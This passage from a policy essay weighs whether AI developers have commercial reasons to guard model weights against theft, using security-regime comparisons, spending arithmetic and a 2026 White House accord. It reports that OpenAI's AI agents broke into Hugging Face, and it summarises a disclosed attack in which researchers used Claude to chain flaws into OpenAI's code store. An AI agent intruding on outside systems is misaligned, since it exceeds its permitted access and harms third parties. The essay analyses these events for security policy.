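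Micron's best protection against Jinhua may have come from the US government. The Commerce Department put Jinhua on a trade blacklist in 2018, restricting its access to American chipmaking technology more than five years before the trial ended. A chip maker needs years and an expensive factory to turn stolen methods into products, which gives a government time to intervene. A laboratory that already has computers and engineers might apply a stolen AI method within weeks and could run stolen weights even sooner, so AI developers can't rely as much on government intervention after a theft.

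### Share prices and security budgets

A fall in the share price could push managers to spend more on security, since it hurts shareholders, who can replace them. American Superconductor's shares fell far enough to give its managers that incentive. But investors can only react to a theft they know about, and the theft from American Superconductor became obvious because the thief was also a customer who stopped paying. If an intelligence service copies a model and keeps quiet, the theft has no effect on the owner's share price.

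In the TSMC case, investors also seem to have punished the company on the receiving end. Tokyo Electron's shares were still down more than 4 percent several days after the news broke, according to Fortune (2025), though this is weak evidence because other news can move a share price by as much. Tokyo Electron needs TSMC's orders, so it has a lot to lose from any suspicion that it benefits from stolen secrets. The same is true of many companies that might be tempted to steal from an AI developer, but not of a foreign intelligence service.

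The link between a theft and later security spending is harder to measure. Google rebuilt its network, TSMC promised better controls and American Superconductor changed its markets, but none has published its security budgets from before and after the theft. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the firms spent close to the privately optimal amount or just fixed the weakness that the theft exposed. A proper study would need to compare firms that had suffered a theft with similar firms that had not, and include thefts that never became public.

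### Who wrote the rules elsewhere

Some industries set their own security standards, while others waited for a government to set them. Mitch and colleagues compared seven US security regimes and looked at why each began.

| What the rules protect | Who set them first | Main reason | Later difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card data | Industry | Widespread fraud, which careless businesses made easier | Some approved scanning tools missed known weaknesses |
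| Electricity grid | Industry | One utility's failure can cut off power elsewhere | Some companies didn't fully follow the voluntary rules |
| Dangerous chemicals | Government | Theft or sabotage could harm people nearby | The law behind the rules expired in 2023 |
| Nuclear plants | Government | A release of radioactive material | None that bears on who should set the rules |
| Health records | Government | Patients' privacy | Audits found widespread non-compliance |
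| Government secrets held by contractors and cloud providers | Government | The government's own security | A 2019 audit found that some defence contractors lacked basic protections |

The card industry is the best example for people who trust commercial motives to improve security. Banks and card companies lose money when criminals steal card numbers from a careless shop, so they wrote a common standard of 12 requirements for every shop and enforced it without waiting for a law.

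By contrast, the owner of a chemical plant may not find it worthwhile to prevent an attack, because one could hurt far more people than the owner would ever compensate. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. The government wrote 18 security standards and required high-risk sites to meet them. Mitch and colleagues explain the nuclear rules the same way.

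Industries organised their own security when poor security cost their members money, and governments stepped in when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. This pattern supports the distinction between private and external loss. Theft by an AI developer's competitors is like card fraud because it costs the developer money, while theft by a state that wants a weapon is more like an attack on a chemical plant, since outsiders would bear most of the harm.

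The table shows who wrote the rules, but it is much weaker evidence of how well protected anyone was. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to judge which regimes produced the best security. They also chose the seven regimes partly for their variety, so the sample is not representative of American industry.

The electricity grid is the most awkward case for the commercial argument, because utilities had a strong shared interest in avoiding blackouts and still needed the government to make them all follow their industry's standards. After a 1965 power failure cut off more than 30 million people, they created a body to set voluntary standards, but some companies didn't fully comply. The body asked for legal power to enforce its rules and got it in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout.

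AI developers would find it harder than the card companies to police each other. A shop that ignores the card standard can lose the right to take cards, but no AI developer can impose a similar penalty on a rival. Card companies can also see fraud in their accounts, so they know roughly what poor security costs them, whereas a developer may never find out that a foreign service has copied its model.

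One weakness in the comparison with chemical plants favours the developers. People know what toxic gas does to a town, but Mitch and colleagues note that there is little precedent for how a security failure at an AI company would harm society. A government that imposed equally strict rules on AI would have less evidence for them, though waiting for a disaster to provide more might be unwise.

The expiry of the chemical rules in 2023 created a natural experiment that can help test the commercial argument. The agency can no longer enforce its standards, so each site's owner is freer to decide how much security to keep. If inspectors went back and found the same guards, locks and access controls, that would suggest that the owners had wanted them anyway. If they found that sites had kept the measures that stop ordinary thieves but dropped the ones that stop terrorists, that would match what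 Gordon and Loeb's model predicts for a company that counts only its own losses.

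## What would raise or lower the level of protection that pays for itself

If a company counts only its own losses, the most security it will buy depends on how much it would lose from a theft, how strong the attackers are and how much defence costs. All three changed quickly in 2026.

### A bigger business has more to lose

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3.6 times its revenue in the first. Losing 5 percent of that business to a competitor would now cost far more, so the private loss from a theft has probably risen too. Models age quickly and free competing models are only months behind, which reduces that loss somewhat.

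A higher valuation can also raise the loss, but only if the theft becomes public. If the news lowers the share price by 1 percent, the owners of a $100 billion company lose $1 billion, and the owners of a $1 trillion company lose $10 billion.

Spending should rise more slowly than the loss, because the company has already bought the cheapest protection. The table uses the earlier example of a developer that starts with a 50 percent chance of theft and can halve that chance for $100 million. The two spending columns differ in what each further halving costs.

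| Private loss from a theft | Best spending if each halving costs twice as much as the last | Best spending if every halving costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.61 billion | $0.51 billion |
| $20 billion | $0.90 billion | $0.61 billion |
| $40 billion | $1.31 billion | $0.71 billion |
| $80 billion | $1.90 billion | $0.81 billion |

When the loss grows eightfold, spending roughly triples in the middle column and rises by about 60 percent in the last. At a small company, spending can grow faster than the loss. Under the middle column's assumptions, a firm whose private loss doubles from $400 million to $800 million should more than double its spending, from about $41 million to $100 million, because it has bought so little protection so far.

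Valuation is also a poor measure of what a company could lose to theft. Investors pay for profits they expect from future models, and the theft of today's weights may do little to reduce those profits. If a company's shares double because investors expect higher profits in 2030, the private loss from a theft in 2026 may barely change.

Growth could matter more where security comes in large steps. In the earlier example, the step needed to stop states cost $3 billion a year and paid for itself only if a state's theft would cost the company more than $6.7 billion. If a developer expects to lose $1 billion from such a theft, that loss would have to grow nearly sevenfold before the step paid for itself. At the pace of Anthropic's third quarter, revenue would grow that much in a little over a year.

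But the step would also cost more, because much of the cost of SL4 comes from delay, and a bigger company loses more sales in a month's delay. Suppose $1 billion of the $3 billion pays for buildings and staff and the other $2 billion is lost sales. If the business grows sevenfold, lost sales rise to $14 billion, so the step costs $15 billion and saves about $3.2 billion a year. Growth therefore makes guards and equipment easier to justify, but does little to justify slower research.

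There are some losses that a company doesn't bear, however large it becomes. In his proposal for the think tank IFP, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war. The flaw doesn't reduce the developer's profits while peace lasts.

### Small teams with AI tools

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, disclosed that they had broken into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that they combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public forum with one in its login system. This gave them access to an employee's account and, through it, to an internal store of OpenAI's code. They reached the code less than 72 hours after they began investigating the first flaw.

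The researchers avoided looking at anything sensitive and proved they had access by submitting a harmless proposed change to the code. Nobody has reported that they reached model weights, but an internal code repository is likely to contain algorithmic secrets.

OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid the team $6,500 under its bug-hunting programme. Kanchwala reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that the team had spent less than $3,000 on AI and that attacks on the forum fell outside the programme's official scope.

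On RAND's scale, $3,000 is an OC2 budget, well below that of a criminal syndicate. The comparison slightly overstates the AI's contribution, because the figure leaves out the pay of three skilled people who had started looking for flaws at AI companies months earlier. The AI's role is clearer from the team's change of models. With Claude Opus 4.8, they found the forum flaw but couldn't exploit it reliably. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, they had a working attack overnight.

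The reward seems low for the access the researchers gained. It was less than the price of the cheapest zero-days, and a dishonest team might have found a buyer for that access. Paying people more to report flaws would be one of the cheaper ways for a developer to improve its security, and the developer has a clear commercial reason to do so.

Developers can restrict their most dangerous models for a while. Anthropic at first gave only a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies access to Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in networks. In June it extended access to 150 more organisations (Insurance Journal, 2026). These restrictions don't apply to freely downloadable models, and OpenAI has described some of those as only a few months behind the frontier in hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research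 environment*. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI says such abilities are unlikely to stay limited to a few American companies for long (OpenAI).

In August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations warned of a "limited window" in which to strengthen defences (CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). Several of these companies sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry. Still, the Hacktron case, in which OpenAI's own systems proved weak, supports the warning.

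### If criminals attack as states do

More capable criminals could make SL4 pay for itself. A profit-seeking company turns down SL4 because it loses little money to the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop. If extortionists could attack as well as an intelligence service, the company could lose a great deal to a theft that only SL4 would prevent.

In the stepped example, SL3 left a 5 percent yearly chance of theft by criminals, and each theft cost the company $10 billion. Suppose AI tools raise that chance to 40 percent and SL4 would cut it to 10 percent. SL4 would then prevent $3 billion a year in losses to criminals and $0.45 billion in losses to states. At a price of $3 billion, the company should buy it, and the public would get better protection from spies at no extra charge.

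This argument is right about attacks over networks but weaker for other kinds of theft. AI helps an attacker find flaws and make more attempts, but it doesn't give a gang a state's legal powers or an agent who joined the target's staff years ago. A company that fears AI-equipped criminals therefore has reason to isolate its servers and review its software, but not to build shielded rooms or restrict its researchers' travel. Algorithmic secrets would gain less protection than weights, because so many of the ways to steal them depend on people.

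A more pessimistic reply is that attackers may overwhelm any defence a company could justify paying for. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI employees expect constant, sophisticated attacks from people using powerful open models that no developer can contain. If each attempt becomes cheaper, a company needs a much stronger defence before attackers give up.

In Ebel and Mitra's model, an attacker keeps trying for as long as it expects to profit. In the earlier example, an extortionist hoped to gain $20 million and paid $1 million for each attempt, and the company could deter it for about $0.9 billion. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $100,000, deterring the extortionist costs about $9.9 billion, almost as much as the $10 billion the company would lose in a theft. If attempts became even slightly cheaper, the company would do better to spend nothing.

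So stronger criminals can make security spending rise or collapse, depending on whether defence improves as fast as attack. In the same example, if each dollar spent on defence also became ten times as effective, the cost of deterrence would fall back to about $1 billion.

### AI-assisted defence

A developer can use AI models to search its own systems for flaws before anyone else does. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Brockman says the company has its coding agent, Codex, help secure its code. Frontier developers have an advantage over most other companies here because they can use their strongest models months before outsiders have anything similar.

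OpenAI thinks AI could shift the economics of security in favour of defenders, because it makes flaws faster and easier to find, rank and fix. Nevo is less optimistic. He argues that attackers can use a new tool straight away, while defenders often have to test it, get approval and coordinate across departments. OpenAI's own advice to other organisations supports his argument. OpenAI recommends that they begin with scans that change nothing, automate gradually and keep people in charge of important decisions.

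The Hacktron case supports both sides. OpenAI repaired its flaw within a day of learning about it, and a similar search of its own systems might have cost it a few thousand dollars. But OpenAI had not found the flaw on its own, despite having some of the best models in the world, and the forum flaw was in software that other companies wrote.

Better tools can reduce both security spending and the chance of theft. In the middle column of the table, a developer with a private loss of $10 billion spends $607 million and accepts a 7.1 percent chance of theft. If every dollar became four times as effective, it would spend about $329 million, and the chance would fall to 3.5 percent. A regulator who looked only at spending would wrongly conclude that the company had become less careful.

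AI-assisted defence does much less to reduce the main drawback of SL4, which is slower research. OpenAI has shown that it will accept some slowdown in other circumstances. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking abilities. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the company slowed its research and greatly expanded its monitoring of agents. That failure was public and embarrassing, unlike a successful theft by an intelligence service.

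### Shared standards and government help

A shared standard can remove much of the cost of slower research, because it slows rivals down too. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a developer $1 billion. If every competitor were also delayed a month, the delay would cost only about $25 million, which is a month's interest on $3 billion at 10 percent a year.

The saving depends on everyone following the standard. Mitch and colleagues say that common requirements can ease the pressure to neglect security if companies trust that their peers must meet them too. An American standard would not bind a Chinese competitor, so a developer whose closest rival was Chinese would still bear most of the loss from a delay.

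Developers don't yet work from a common standard. Mitch and colleagues found that the published frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on several, including US government guidance, an accountants' standard and RAND's security levels. Developers do cooperate on related problems other than theft. For example, OpenAI works with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum to agree on how attackers might misuse their models for hacking.

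Government help increases the protection a company gets for each dollar it spends. If an agency warns a company that a foreign service has approached a particular supplier, the company can fix that weakness first. Nevo proposes faster security clearances for key staff so that agencies can share such warnings. He would also have government hackers test important AI systems every three months, sometimes with an employee's login details, and require companies to fix serious weaknesses quickly. Better vetting would reduce the chance of hiring a spy, which network security cannot do.

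This help doesn't raise the company's private loss, so it has to be large. In the stepped example, a step costing $3 billion a year saved the company $0.85 billion a year, including its benefit against ordinary criminals. The government would have to cut the price by at least $2.15 billion a year before the company wanted to buy it. The public's benefit would still far exceed that cost. But without conditions on the help, a company might accept the warnings and free tests and stay at SL3.

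### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to govern AI security. The descriptions and ratings below are theirs, except for the second column, which restates each approach in terms of the company's calculation.

| Approach | What it changes for the company | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law on all developers of high-risk models | Adds a cost for weak security, through fines or an order to stop operating | High | Heavy |
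| Authorisation to sell AI to the federal government | Adds a reward for strong security, in the form of federal contracts | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Adds a reward in reputation, and a public embarrassment if the company loses its certificate | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Makes some security cheaper but adds no penalty or reward | Low | Light |

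As a rough test, federal contracts would close the $2.15 billion gap only if a developer expected them to add at least that much profit each year. A certificate would have to bring in as much from customers who prefer certified suppliers. Those customers care about their own data, so they would probably pay for good SL3 security and not much more. The industry body would also have a reason to set easy standards, because strict ones could discourage companies from joining.

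Legal penalties could close the gap, but probably only if they were severe. A $100 million fine would be cheaper than compliance. An order to stop operating could cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion in revenue each week at its third-quarter rate, so a two-week suspension would be enough if the company were certain to be caught. If inspectors had only a one-in-five chance of catching it, the suspension would have to last more than eight weeks.

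A company's chance of being caught breaking security rules depends on how many investigators the regulator has. The US office that investigates breaches of health privacy lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while complaints and incidents rose sharply. The government can also let its rules go out of date. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. An AI rule left unchanged for that long would be of little use against attackers whose tools improve within months.

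The arithmetic therefore supports the high rating for legally enforced standards, unless the government is willing to pay for most of the protection itself.

### The December agreement on auditors

The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #83*). The accord's standards include independent audits and protections against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

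The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after meeting with the signatories. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, and also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

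None of these commitments sets a level of protection against states. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the auditors are to "monitor model safety" and that the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Because these measures address how a model behaves and RAND's levels are based on who can steal it, a company could meet every deadline and remain at SL3.

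For now, the accord is closest to self-regulation in RAND's scheme. It includes outside audits, as in the certification approach, but a company that fails an audit has no certificate to lose. An audit might still reveal cheap fixes that a profit-seeking company would want to make even without that penalty.

The minimum standards due in January could go further by requiring companies to protect model weights and naming the class of attacker they must stop. Auditors could then test a company's security against that requirement. Without it, they could only hold each company to its own standard, and Anthropic's current standard does not cover attacks by the most capable states.
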